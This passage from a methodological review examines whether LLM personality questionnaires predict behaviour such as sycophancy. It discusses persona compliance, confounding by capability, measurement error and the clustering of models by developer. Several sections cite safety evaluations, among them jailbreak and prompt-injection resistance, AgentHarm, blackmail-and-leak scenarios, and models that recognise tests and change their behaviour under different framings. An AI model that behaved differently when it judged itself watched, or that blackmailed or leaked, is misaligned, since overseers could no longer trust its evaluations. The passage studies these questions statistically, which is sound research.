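Most models give similar answers each time they take a questionnaire, which leaves little variation to correlate with behavior. Researchers often create variation by assigning personas. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) did so explicitly to make the answers as varied as possible. But if researchers tell a model to be a warm person who avoids conflict, and it follows the instruction, it will rate itself as agreeable and also agree with users. Both the rating and the behavior result from the prompt, so their correlation shows that the model plays the character consistently but provides little evidence about the model's own tendencies.

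Lee and colleagues measured this obedience with TRAIT, a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a situation and offers four responses, two typical of people high in a trait and two typical of people low in it. They told four models to be high or low in each of eight traits and calculated how often the models' choices fit the assigned level. GPT-4 scored 95.2, GPT-3.5 88.3, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model 83.8 and Llama 2 7B Chat 73.3.

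These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The results fit the idea that larger models follow personas better, but four models can't establish it, particularly since OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4. The gap between the two 7-billion-parameter models was also larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

Another weakness of the score is that a model gets credit for its default behavior. Llama 2 chose the conscientious options 81.6% of the time with no assigned personality and 81.2% when told to be highly conscientious. The instruction had no visible effect, but the 81.2% still counts as a fairly good result. When told to have low conscientiousness, Llama 2 still chose those options 46.9% of the time. The difference between the rates under the two instructions is a better measure of compliance. It was 34 percentage points for Llama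 2 and 93 for GPT-4.

Compliance also varied with the assigned character and the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 followed instructions almost perfectly for most traits, but when told to be highly psychopathic, it chose the psychopathic options 37%, 80% or nearly 100% of the time, depending on which of three prompts it received. GPT-3.5 chose them more than 97% of the time with all three. GPT-4 could almost certainly play the role, so its training probably made it resist some versions of it.

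### Agreeable characters and sycophancy

The most extensive study of personas and sycophancy is *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, by Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026). They wrote descriptions of 275 characters, such as a trauma therapist and a private equity partner who strips companies of their assets. Each of 13 open models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, rated every character on 40 agreeableness statements, half of them reverse-worded. Each model then played every character while responding to 4,950 opinions from users, most of which ended in a question like "Don't you agree?" The sycophancy score is the average over all classifiable replies, where agreement counts as 1, partial agreement or partial disagreement as 0.5, and disagreement as 0.

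Each correlation below is for one model, across the 275 characters. The spread is the standard deviation of the characters' agreeableness scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Correlation of agreeableness with sycophancy | Spread of agreeableness | Average sycophancy with personas | Sycophancy without a persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.20 | 5% | 36% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.20 | 6% | 12% |
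| Granite 3.3 2B | 0.80 | 0.24 | 4% | 17% |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 14% | 36% |
| LFM2 2.6B | 0.64 | 0.18 | 18% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.23 | 29% | 46% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.42 | 0.06 | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.22 | 32% | 40% |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 0.16 | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.08 | 59% | 37% |
| Yi 6B Chat | −0.29 | 0.09 | 54% | 51% |
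| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 0.21 | 40% | 39% |

Nine of the 13 correlations are positive and significant. Shah and colleagues conclude that agreeableness reliably predicts the sycophancy that a persona induces. This conclusion is fair for most of these models, but some of the effects are small in practice. Llama 3.1 has the highest correlation, but its average score was 9% for the more agreeable half of the characters and 1% for the other half. The effect for SmolLM3 is 2.33 standard deviations in the abstract but 0.46 in the detailed results.

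It is less clear that the task measures sycophancy. The users' opinions did not depend on what the model or the character thought, so a character who sincerely shares an opinion counts as sycophantic. One opinion was that people who discuss their mental health at work are just looking for attention. A therapist would reject this because of professional experience rather than low agreeableness. Presenting each opinion and its opposite to the same character would separate sincere agreement from flattery.

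The results are of very little use for understanding the models without a persona. The questionnaire asked how well each statement described the character, so the agreeableness scores measure how a model interprets the character's description. The study has no agreeableness scores for the models themselves.

The sycophancy scores without a persona are also hard to reconcile with the pattern across characters. For Llama 3.1, the fitted line is:

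sycophancy = −0.11 + 0.35 × agreeableness

The line predicts a sycophancy score of only 24% even for a character with the maximum agreeableness of 1, but the model without a persona scored 36%. Without a persona, Phi-4 Mini, Granite 3.3 and MiniCPM4 also scored higher than the line predicts for maximum agreeableness, though by smaller margins. Shah and colleagues suggest that this happens because a persona gives a model something to anchor its behavior.

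A model can follow a persona when it answers a questionnaire but largely ignore it in its behavior, as GPT-OSS did. Its agreeableness ratings varied as much as Llama's, but its sycophancy stayed close to 40% whichever character it played. Going from the lowest possible agreeableness to the highest lowered sycophancy by just 6 percentage points. The correlation of −0.48 between the two looks substantial only because sycophancy varied so little.

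Other studies suggest that this is common. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* cites earlier work in which personas strongly affected models' survey answers but had little effect on how they labeled texts. Kocielnik and colleagues found that personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make behavior match them. Han and colleagues also tested whether agreeable personas change both self-reports and sycophancy. Self-reports and behavior therefore won't always correlate across personas, but when they do, instruction following is the obvious explanation.

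### Pooling base and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning can create a correlation without any persona, if a study includes models from before and after it. Take six imaginary models that rate their own agreeableness and then play a game in which they can cooperate:

| Model | Type | Self-reported agreeableness (1–5) | Cooperative choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | base | 2.8 | 42% |
| 2 | base | 3.0 | 36% |
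| 3 | base | 3.2 | 42% |
| 4 | instruction-tuned | 3.8 | 62% |
| 5 | instruction-tuned | 4.0 | 56% |
| 6 | instruction-tuned | 4.2 | 62% |

The correlation is 0.91 across all six models, which is significant even in such a small sample (the threshold is 0.81), but it is exactly zero within each type. The instruction-tuned models average 1 point higher on agreeableness and 20 percentage points higher on cooperation, and this difference produces the entire correlation. Subtracting each type's average from its members' scores removes the correlation. The study in effect has only two data points, the averages of the two types, and a straight line can be drawn through any two points.

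The questionnaire scores in this example are realistic. On TRAIT, five tuned models averaged 78.3 for agreeableness, and four base models averaged 66.7. For the "dark" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, the tuned models averaged 9.3 and the base models 27.0. Lee and colleagues also followed Llama 2 7B through two stages of post-training. Training on example conversations raised its agreeableness by 22.9 points, and further training on people's or models' preferences between answers changed it by less than 1 point.

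The cause may have been the content of the examples rather than better instruction following. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to label the examples as high or low in each trait. For seven of the eight traits, the model's score moved toward whichever level was more common among the examples. A difference between base and tuned models can therefore come from anything that post-training changes, and adjusting for an IFEval score would not necessarily remove it.

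Tuning must also shift behavior in a consistent direction to produce a correlation, which it doesn't always do. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared base and tuned versions of several models on prosocial values. Questionnaire scores rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but scores based on the probabilities with which the models generate text rose in only seven and fell in five. With behavior like that, pooling base and tuned models would add more noise than correlation. Researchers can easily check the effect of pooling by marking base and tuned models in the scatter plot and computing the correlation within each group.

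### When it is a confound and when a moderator

Instruction following can be a confound when a study compares different models. When a study compares personas within one model, the model stays the same, so instruction following can't be a confound, but it can act as a moderator by determining how strong the correlation between questionnaire answers and behavior looks.

A simple calculation shows how. Let P be the agreeableness of the assigned character, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let k be how closely a model follows its personas. The model's questionnaire score A and its sycophancy S are then:

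A = k × P + e

S = k × P + f

Here e and f are unrelated random errors, each with a variance of 0.25. The correlation across personas is k² / (k² + 0.25), which is 0.80 for a model that follows its personas fully (k = 1), 0.50 when k = 0.5, and 0.14 when k = 0.2. In this example no model has any tendency of its own to be agreeable. A researcher who ranked the models by these correlations might conclude that agreeableness matters more in some of them, even though they differ only in how closely they follow their personas.

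The data from Shah and colleagues roughly fit this account. The spread of agreeableness scores is a crude indicator of k on the questionnaire, since a model that ignores the personas would give all of them similar scores. In three of the four models with the smallest spread, there is no positive correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy. Across all 13 models, the spread correlates at about 0.52 with the size of the agreeableness–sycophancy correlation, just short of the 0.55 needed for significance. GPT-OSS is the clearest exception, because it followed the personas on the questionnaire but not in the task.

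The same data also show confounding between models. All 13 models rated the same 275 characters, so their average agreeableness ratings should be about the same. Ten of them averaged between 0.40 and 0.46. Qwen 3 0.6B, Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B averaged 0.54 to 0.59, near the midpoint of the scale, as indiscriminate answers would. These three models also had the highest sycophancy. As a result, average agreeableness and average sycophancy correlate at about 0.69 across all 13 models, but at −0.12 without those three.

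Attributing the 0.69 to a trait would be wrong because the three models barely distinguished between a monk and an asset stripper. Poor instruction following and low general capability are both plausible causes. Two of the three are the smallest models in the study, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

### Controls

The simplest control is to test models without a persona, and any claim about a model's default behavior requires it. If questionnaire scores predict behavior across personas but not across models without personas, the questionnaire is measuring the effect of the persona prompt. However, models without personas may differ too little for a small study to detect a relation between scores and behavior.

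Researchers could also give instructions that conflict with the trait, such as assigning an agreeable character for the questionnaire and a disagreeable one for the task. If the model's behavior follows the second character, the usual correlation across personas came from using the same prompt for both. To test unprompted traits, they could give the questionnaire without a persona and then tell every model to stand firm in the task, or tell every model to defer to the user. If the questionnaire still predicts which models give in more, that would suggest a disposition rather than obedience alone.

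Models that follow instructions poorly stay close to their default behavior whatever the prompt says, so their results would be ambiguous. For example, when Llama 2 remained fairly conscientious despite instructions to the contrary, it may have had a trait that is hard to change by prompting, or it may just have been bad at playing the role. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a compliance score from a task unrelated to the trait.

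IFEval is the obvious candidate for measuring instruction following, but *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it consists of formatting instructions and can overstate how well a model follows instructions, because it doesn't check whether the content is adequate. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) also found that scores fell under a stricter measure, which required models to perform reliably across reworded and otherwise altered versions of IFEval's prompts. One model fell from 92.1% to 71.0% and another from 58.0% to 22.2%.

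Playing a rude or careless character goes against what developers train chatbots to do, so a test of unusual instructions would be more relevant. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a benchmark of this kind. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) goes further and separates compliance from ability. It gives each question twice, once with a normal instruction and once with an instruction that requires a different answer from the usual one. The failure rate counts only questions that the model can solve:

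failure rate = solved questions on which the model still gives the usual answer / all solved questions

Suppose one model can solve 90 of 100 questions and another can solve 30. Each gives the usual answer to 18 of the questions it can solve, despite an instruction that conflicts with that answer. Both models therefore fail to follow the instruction on 18% of all questions. But as a share of the questions each can solve, the first model's failure rate is 20% (18 of 90) and the second's is 60% (18 of 30), so the second is much less compliant. The comparison is still imperfect because the weaker model's rate comes from easier questions.

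A study with such a compliance score could check whether models that comply better also show stronger correlations between questionnaire answers and behavior across personas, as they should if instruction following produces those correlations. In a study without personas, the score could serve as a proxy for instruction following, separate from general capability. Both uses require enough models that differ in compliance but not in capability, and these may be hard to find.

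## Adjusting for capability with partial correlation and regression

Once researchers have a capability score for every model, they can estimate how closely self-report and behavior would correlate among equally capable models. The estimate depends heavily on how well the score measures capability, and adjusting for the score can remove some of the variation in the trait itself along with the confounding.

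### The formula and its equivalents

The partial correlation between agreeableness A and sycophancy S, adjusted for capability C, requires only the three ordinary correlations:

r(A,S | C) = [r(A,S) − r(A,C) × r(S,C)] / √[(1 − r(A,C)²) × (1 − r(S,C)²)]

The numerator is the raw correlation minus the correlation that capability alone would create. The denominator rescales this difference, as in the earlier calculation with remainders. In the first example of agreeableness and sycophancy, the raw correlation was −0.42, but the numerator is zero, so the partial correlation is also zero.

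Researchers can get the same number by calculating those remainders, usually called residuals, and correlating them. They fit one line that predicts agreeableness from capability and another that predicts sycophancy from capability. A model's residual on each trait is its actual score minus the score the line predicts. If the line predicts an agreeableness score of 3.9 and the model scores 4.2, its residual is +0.3. This method takes longer than the formula, but a plot of the residuals shows whether one or two unusual models produce the result.

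A third option is a multiple regression that predicts sycophancy from agreeableness and capability together. When all three variables are standardized, the coefficient for agreeableness has the same numerator as the partial correlation, but its denominator is 1 − r(A,C)². It is therefore zero exactly when the partial correlation is zero, and both give the same p-value. Unlike the partial correlation, the coefficient estimates how much sycophancy changes with each one-unit increase in agreeableness among equally capable models.

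All three versions depend on the distances between capability scores, which can be somewhat arbitrary. Using ranks avoids this. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ranked models on the predictor, the outcome and capability, regressed the first two sets of ranks on the third, and computed Spearman's correlation between the residuals. The traditional method uses Pearson's correlation in the last step. In one analysis of 18 models, switching methods changed one estimate from 0.41 to 0.49 and another from 0.47 to 0.41, so researchers should say which they used.

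### What an imperfect capability score leaves behind

The formula removes all of capability's influence only if the capability score contains no error. Suppose its reliability is 0.7, with the other 30% of its variance due to noise or to skills specific to a few benchmarks. This weakens its correlations by a factor of √0.7, or 0.84, from 0.7 to 0.59 for agreeableness and from −0.6 to −0.50 for sycophancy. Their product is −0.294, which gives:

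r(A,S | score) = (−0.42 + 0.294) / √(0.657 × 0.748) = −0.18

In this example nothing connects agreeableness and sycophancy except capability, yet a researcher who adjusts for capability still finds a negative correlation. Epidemiologists call this residual confounding. Its size depends on the reliability of the score:

| Reliability of the capability score | Partial correlation that remains |
|---|---|
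| 1.00 (no error) | 0.00 |
| 0.89 (GPQA Diamond in a sample of 156 models) | −0.07 |
| 0.70 | −0.18 |
| 0.50 | −0.27 |
| 0.29 (parameter count in a sample of 591 open models) | −0.34 |
| 0.00 (equivalent to no adjustment) | −0.42 |

In the two examples, the share of variance in general capability that each measure explains comes from the studies described earlier. Controlling for parameter count would remove only about a fifth of the false correlation, if parameter count affects the two scores only through capability.

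The same error makes it harder to detect a link that capability masks. In the earlier example, where the raw correlation was zero and the partial correlation was +0.74, adjusting for a capability score with a reliability of 0.7 would recover only +0.42. Errors in the questionnaire are less harmful because they weaken a real partial correlation but cannot create one. They shrink the questionnaire's correlations with behavior and with capability by the same factor.

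*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows how general the problem is. In one of its simulations, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Over 120 simulated days, sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, adjusting for the ratings left a statistically significant but false link between sales and deaths 92% of the time.

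Larger samples make false positives more likely, because they give the test more power to detect the confounding that the adjustment didn't remove. The false positive rate should be 5%, but in the example with a reliability of 0.7, about 13% of studies with 25 models would report a significant partial correlation, rising to about 43% with 100 models and 95% with 400.

Adjusting for even a very good composite leaves some of the correlation that general capability produces. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports scores for 45 models on 13 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.66, and it fell to 0.09 after adjustment for each model's average on the other 11. If a single factor produced all the correlations, an average of 11 tasks would have a reliability of 11 × 0.66 / (1 + 10 × 0.66), or 0.96, and adjusting for that average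 would leave a correlation of about 0.08. The observed 0.09 is therefore hardly evidence that the typical pair of tasks shares anything beyond that factor. Pairs of tasks that test the same kind of skill are an exception, with an average partial correlation of 0.38.

### Correcting for the error

Structural equation models can correct for measurement error by treating capability as a latent variable that several benchmarks measure imperfectly, as factor analysis does. They also estimate how this variable, rather than any one benchmark score, relates to questionnaire scores and behavior.

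Researchers with only one capability score have to assume its reliability, then divide the score's correlations with the other variables by the square root of that reliability before computing the partial correlation. In the example, assuming the correct reliability of 0.7 restores the true correlations and gives a partial correlation of zero. Assuming 0.8 gives −0.08 and assuming 0.6 gives +0.14, so a modest error in the assumed reliability can reverse the sign.

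Westfall and Yarkoni therefore recommend repeating the analysis over a range of plausible reliabilities. They did this with questionnaire data from 604 adults to test whether a trait called Honesty-Humility predicts self-reported drug use beyond what the Big Five predict. The effect was statistically significant only if the questionnaires' reliabilities were at least 0.78. The average estimated reliability was 0.74, so the evidence was weak at best. An ordinary regression would not have accounted for unreliable measurement.

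The correction also requires far more data. In their simulations with a strong confound, detecting a partial correlation of 0.30 with 80% probability took about 80 observations when the control variable had no error, 180 when its reliability was 0.8 and 1,200 when its reliability was 0.4. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.20 took about 200, 400 and 2,300. No questionnaire study described so far has compared that many models. With 25 or 50 models, the correction is mainly useful for checking whether leftover capability could explain a partial correlation.

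Researchers can use a reliability estimate from a larger benchmark analysis only if their models vary as much in capability. Suppose a score has a reliability of 0.89 in a wide sample. If a study includes only strong models, whose capability has half the standard deviation, the true variance falls to a quarter while the error variance stays the same. The reliability drops to 0.67, and adjusting for the score controls for capability much less well.

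### Removing part of the trait

Adjusting for capability can also remove a trait's real effect. Suppose a conscientious model checks its work, which improves its benchmark scores and helps it avoid careless mistakes in a behavioral task. If self-reported conscientiousness correlates 0.6 with the capability score, and the capability score correlates 0.6 with careful behavior, the raw correlation between self-report and behavior could be 0.36 and the partial correlation zero. Confounding by capability would produce the same correlations, so only other evidence can show whether capability caused the self-reports or conscientiousness caused the benchmark scores.

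There is experimental evidence that training a trait can raise capability scores. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared two models trained with the same amount of compute. One received the usual reinforcement learning data. The other received the same data with 5% replaced by conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The second model did better on 44 of 53 alignment evaluations and gained 4.7 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 7.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. Adjusting for these benchmarks in a study of many such models would remove part of the effect of the trait training.

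Adjusting for capability is probably still useful despite this effect. Reported GPQA scores in Wang and colleagues' sample ranged from 28% to 77%, so a gain of 4.7 points would account for little of the variation. Over-adjustment is a bigger risk when models have similar capability and differ mainly in post-training.

Some questionnaires also count ability as part of a trait. Openness scales often contain statements about understanding ideas quickly, and a capable model that agrees with them is describing itself correctly. Adjusting for capability then changes what the score measures, leaving mainly curiosity or imagination.

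Adjusting for a capability score can create a correlation if both the trait and the behavior affect the score. Suppose a researcher measures capability by people's preferences between chatbot replies, and people prefer models that are agreeable and models that flatter them. If the score has a correlation of 0.5 with both agreeableness and flattery, and the two are uncorrelated with each other, their partial correlation is (0 − 0.25) / 0.75, or −0.33. This is because, among models that people like equally, the less agreeable ones must have something else that people like, such as flattery. Scores based on tasks with objectively correct answers are much less prone to this problem.

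### Curved relations

The effect of capability may not be linear. If the relation is curved but always rises or always falls, ranking the scores before computing the correlation solves most of the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a partial rank correlation for this reason.

Using ranks doesn't help if the relation between capability and the scores changes direction. Suppose weak models and strong models both average 3 on agreeableness and 20% on sycophancy, while models in the middle average 4 and 40%. With equal numbers of weak and strong models, capability has a correlation of zero with both scores. A linear or rank adjustment then leaves the correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy unchanged, even though capability accounts for the entire pattern. Researchers can check for this by plotting both scores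 against capability or by adding the square of capability to the regression.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on sentence-comparison tasks and tested them repeatedly during training. They then correlated the models' accuracy on pairs of unfamiliar test sets, after adjusting for accuracy on the familiar one. Adjusting with straight lines and with smooth curves gave similar results. But their control variable was accuracy on a closely related test, so this is weak evidence about how capability relates to questionnaire answers. In a sample of 25 models, a flexible curve can also fit random variation, which makes the adjustment less accurate.

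### What adjustment changed in studies of behavior

Several studies from 2026 adjust for capability or model size when comparing models. They relate behavior measures to one another or to task performance, not to trait questionnaires, so they do not show whether self-reports predict behavior. But they have the same statistical problems as questionnaire studies and use similar numbers of models.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models read transcripts of conversations and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. In a separate experiment, most of the same models received harmful requests with different framings, such as a statement that the situation was hypothetical or that a grader would assess the answer. Models that recognized tests better changed their behavior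 less when the framing changed, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Adjusting for the logarithm of parameter count barely changed the correlation, to −0.77.

That adjustment was unlikely to change much, because model size was only weakly related to how well models recognized tests. A tenfold increase in parameters raised AUROC by about 0.07, while instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Parameter count is also a poor measure of general capability, so adjusting for a benchmark score might have changed more, as it did in the study by Dong and colleagues.

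Even so, capability alone is unlikely to explain a correlation this strong. By the product rule, it would need correlations of about 0.89 in magnitude with both measures. If those correlations were 0.7 and −0.7, a partial correlation of −0.59 would remain. The correlation was also −0.74 among instruction-tuned models alone, so mixing base and tuned models did not produce it. It was the only significant result among 15 correlations, but its p-value was below 0.001, small enough to survive a correction for 15 tests. A more likely problem is that models which refuse nearly every harmful request have little room to change, whatever the framing.

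Wang and colleagues found another link that capability does not explain. They studied up to 22 models on benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. One of these benchmarks, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful multi-step task a model completes. A separate test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Across 19 models, safety on the two tests correlated at +0.72 after adjusting for capability, measured as the average of standardized MMLU and GPQA results.

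Capability explains little of the correlation between AgentHarm safety and jailbreak safety. It correlated only +0.08 with jailbreak safety across 21 models, so it could have created a correlation of at most about 0.08. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so they should correlate strongly if they work as intended, and the correlation is no evidence of a broader safety trait. AgentHarm safety had a partial correlation of only +0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

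Capability mattered more in a study of how models deal with vague requests. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a simulated user who began with an unclear goal. The models could ask questions before deciding what the user wanted, and the researchers measured how highly each model ranked the correct task among 15 candidates. Models' ability to do the work explained 43% of the variance in this score on professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark and 50% on programming tasks from Terminal-Bench. A component unrelated to capability explained another 39% on each benchmark.

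Those percentages correspond to correlations of about 0.66 and 0.71. If the two capability scores measured the same ability, that ability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.46 between identifying the right task on one benchmark and on the other. The researchers also included a shopping task and measured how well the three rankings of models agreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.62 before they adjusted each ranking for capability and 0.58 after. These values are equivalent to average rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.37, so most of the agreement remained.

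Some of it may still be due to general capability. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on the shopping benchmark when the request was clear, and Dai and colleagues treat this task as holding capability constant. But the models included a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which differ greatly in general capability. Models with similar scores on an easy benchmark can still differ in how well they work out what a user means, so adjusting for those scores removes little of the influence of general capability.

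Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for shared structure across many evaluations at once. They collected the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations, which covered deception, sycophancy, factual accuracy and other behavior. Their capability score was the average of standardized results in science, mathematics and programming. They regressed every evaluation on it and repeated their analysis with the residuals:

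| Measure of shared structure | Raw scores | After adjustment | Range expected by chance after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between evaluations | 0.107 | 0.063 | −0.020 to 0.029 |
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 28.2% | 28.8% | 15.3% to 20.8% |
| Average correlation between an evaluation and its prediction from the others | 0.288 | 0.165 | −0.097 to 0.101 |

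The average correlation and the predictions both weakened by about 40%, but neither fell to the level expected by chance. The first component's share did not fall at all, probably because strong negative correlations increase it just as positive ones do, whereas in the average they cancel positive ones out. The adjusted correlations are weak, averaging 0.063. A model's result on one alignment evaluation is therefore usually almost no help in predicting its result on another, so a questionnaire score that predicts one of them may fail to predict the rest.

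### Metrics, small samples and the choice of models

How strongly capability correlates with a behavior can depend on the formula used to score it. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues studied, models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Three metrics computed from the same answers gave different results. Across 20 models, MMLU correlated +0.76 with the official F1 score and +0.71 with the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe records, but only +0.16 with accuracy on safe records alone. A model that always answers "unsafe" would get an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Adjusting such a score for capability does not make it a good measure of behavior.

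Some correlations in small samples disappeared as more models were added. In the first seven models, those that recognized more safe records on R-Judge were less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. This looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models. A quarter of the random sets of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, which is about what chance would produce for two unrelated scores. The correlation between MMLU and recognizing safe records also fell, from 0.85 in the first nine models to 0.16 in 20.

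Adjusting for capability does not make up for a small number of models, because a partial correlation is at least as uncertain as a raw one. With 18 models, Wang and colleagues had the conventional 80% power to detect only correlations of about 0.62 or stronger. They found no significant partial correlation between any of three safety benchmarks and success in customer service tasks, but they rightly say that meaningful relations could still exist. With 25 models and one control variable, the smallest partial correlation detectable with the same power is about 0.55. Detecting one of 0.20 would take about 195 models, even if the score measured capability perfectly.

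The result also depends on which models are in the sample. Among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, capability correlated −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. Wang and colleagues then added 19 newer or previously untested models, among which the correlation was +0.07. Across all 40 models, it was −0.16. The difference between the two samples could be due to chance, but an adjustment based on the first might not be right for the second.

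Researchers may also select models by capability without intending to. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the information it retrieves, and its usual score covers only valid replies. The share of valid replies ranged from 39% to 100% across models and correlated +0.55 with capability. Weak models' scores therefore came from a smaller, possibly unusual part of the test. Wang and colleagues checked how much this mattered by recalculating the partial correlation between InjecAgent and avoiding blackmail and leaks. It was 0.28 for valid replies alone, 0.26 when every invalid reply counted as safe, and 0.40 when every invalid reply counted as a successful attack.

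Selecting models by popularity creates a different problem. A sample of widely used chatbots may include some that became popular because they are very capable and others because they are pleasant to talk to. Capability and agreeableness could then correlate negatively in the sample even if they are unrelated among all models. Adjusting for capability cannot fully correct this selection bias, especially if the behavior under study also affects popularity.

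### Models from the same developer

Ordinary significance tests assume that models are independent, but models from one developer are not. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) gives typical correlations between related models' benchmark results of 0.44 to 0.65 for a base model and its instruction-tuned version, about 0.78 for successive versions of a model, and about 0.90 for snapshots of one model during training.

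A simple formula shows how this reduces the information in a sample. Suppose a study includes n models, with m from each developer, and differences between developers account for a share d₁ of the variance in one score and d₂ in the other. If the scores are unrelated, their correlation is about as uncertain as it would be with this many independent models:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × d₁ × d₂]

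After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues estimated that developers accounted for about 34% of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% of the variation in jailbreak safety. If two scores had these shares, 24 models, four from each of six developers, would provide as much information about their correlation as about 15 independent models. A partial correlation would then need to reach 0.53, rather than 0.41, to be significant.

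Resampling developers instead of models gives a more realistic range of uncertainty. Researchers draw developers at random, with replacement, include all of each chosen developer's models, and recalculate the partial correlation. For the correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety, the 95% interval was +0.17 to +0.97. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result, and when the researchers assumed that both were very safe, the estimate fell to +0.46, with an interval of −0.22 to +0.90. The link therefore seems real among the models that completed the test, but its strength is very uncertain.

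A simpler check, leave-one-developer-out, repeats the analysis with each developer's models removed in turn to show which developers matter. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was +0.02 with all developers included, but it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 in this check, so a single developer's models could hide or create a moderate relation. The agreement that Dai and colleagues found across three tasks was steadier, ranging from 0.49 to 0.64 after adjustment for capability.

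*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) used this check to test whether translated benchmarks predict results on benchmarks originally written in the same language. It covered 29 models from 17 families and controlled for parameter count and a reading benchmark. Four of the seven relations kept their direction and significance whichever family was left out. Two others were positive in the full sample but depended on which models the sample included.

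In the expanded sample that Wang and colleagues tested, the relationship between capability and safety differed by developer, which removing one developer at a time does not show. Within OpenAI's eight models and within Anthropic's five, the more capable ones were safer both on jailbreaks and on blackmail and leaks, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.71. Within Meta's, Google's and Mistral's models, four each, the more capable ones were less safe on both, with correlations from −0.40 to −1.00. Among the five Qwen models, the more capable ones resisted jailbreaks better (+0.80) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (−0.90).

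With only four to eight models per developer, chance could account for many of these differences. But if more capable models really are safer at some developers and less safe at others, a single regression line through all the models won't fit any developer's models well. The residuals would then still contain part of capability's effect, and two behavior scores with the same pattern could correlate because of that remaining effect.

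Studying models from one developer removes differences between developers, but the models are still not independent of one another. Jagadeesh and colleagues analyzed 13 models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, and many were successive versions. To estimate what chance would produce, they shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models, which also removes any trend over time. If OpenAI's safety training improved from one release to the next, many evaluations would improve together more than expected by chance. Adjusting for capability would remove this trend only to the extent that safety and capability improved at the same pace.

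When a sample includes several developers, researchers can control for developer by subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores. This removes everything a developer's models have in common, including average differences in post-training. It also removes any real trait differences between developers, which may be what a user choosing between chatbots wants to know. With 24 models from six developers, the threshold for a significant partial correlation rises to about 0.47. A developer with only one model contributes nothing, which would exclude the Anthropic, Google and Cohere models from the original sample of 22.

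## Comparing models of equal capability and one model with itself

Instead of adjusting for capability afterward, researchers can choose comparisons in which it hardly varies. They can pair models with similar capability scores, compare variants of one base model, or test a single model repeatedly under different conditions. These designs answer different questions:

| Design | What stays fixed | What still varies | Question it answers |
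|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Measured capability | Developer, post-training, instruction following, errors in the capability score | Of two equally capable models, does the one with the higher questionnaire score show more of the behavior? |
| Variants of one base model | Architecture, size and pretraining | Post-training and whatever it changes, possibly including capability | When training changes a model's questionnaire score, does its behavior change too? |
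| Repeated runs of one model | The model itself | Prompts, sampling settings and earlier conversation | When a model describes itself differently, does it behave differently? |

### Pairs matched on a capability score

Matching does not require researchers to assume that capability has a straight-line effect on either score. They do have to decide how large a capability gap to accept within a pair, which is called the tolerance. Take eight imaginary models:

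| Model | Capability index | Self-reported agreeableness (1–5) | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 3.1 | 62% |
| B | 121 | 3.5 | 69% |
| C | 128 | 3.4 | 60% |
| D | 133 | 3.9 | 65% |
| E | 140 | 3.8 | 56% |
| F | 142 | 4.2 | 62% |
| G | 150 | 4.1 | 52% |
| H | 151 | 4.4 | 57% |

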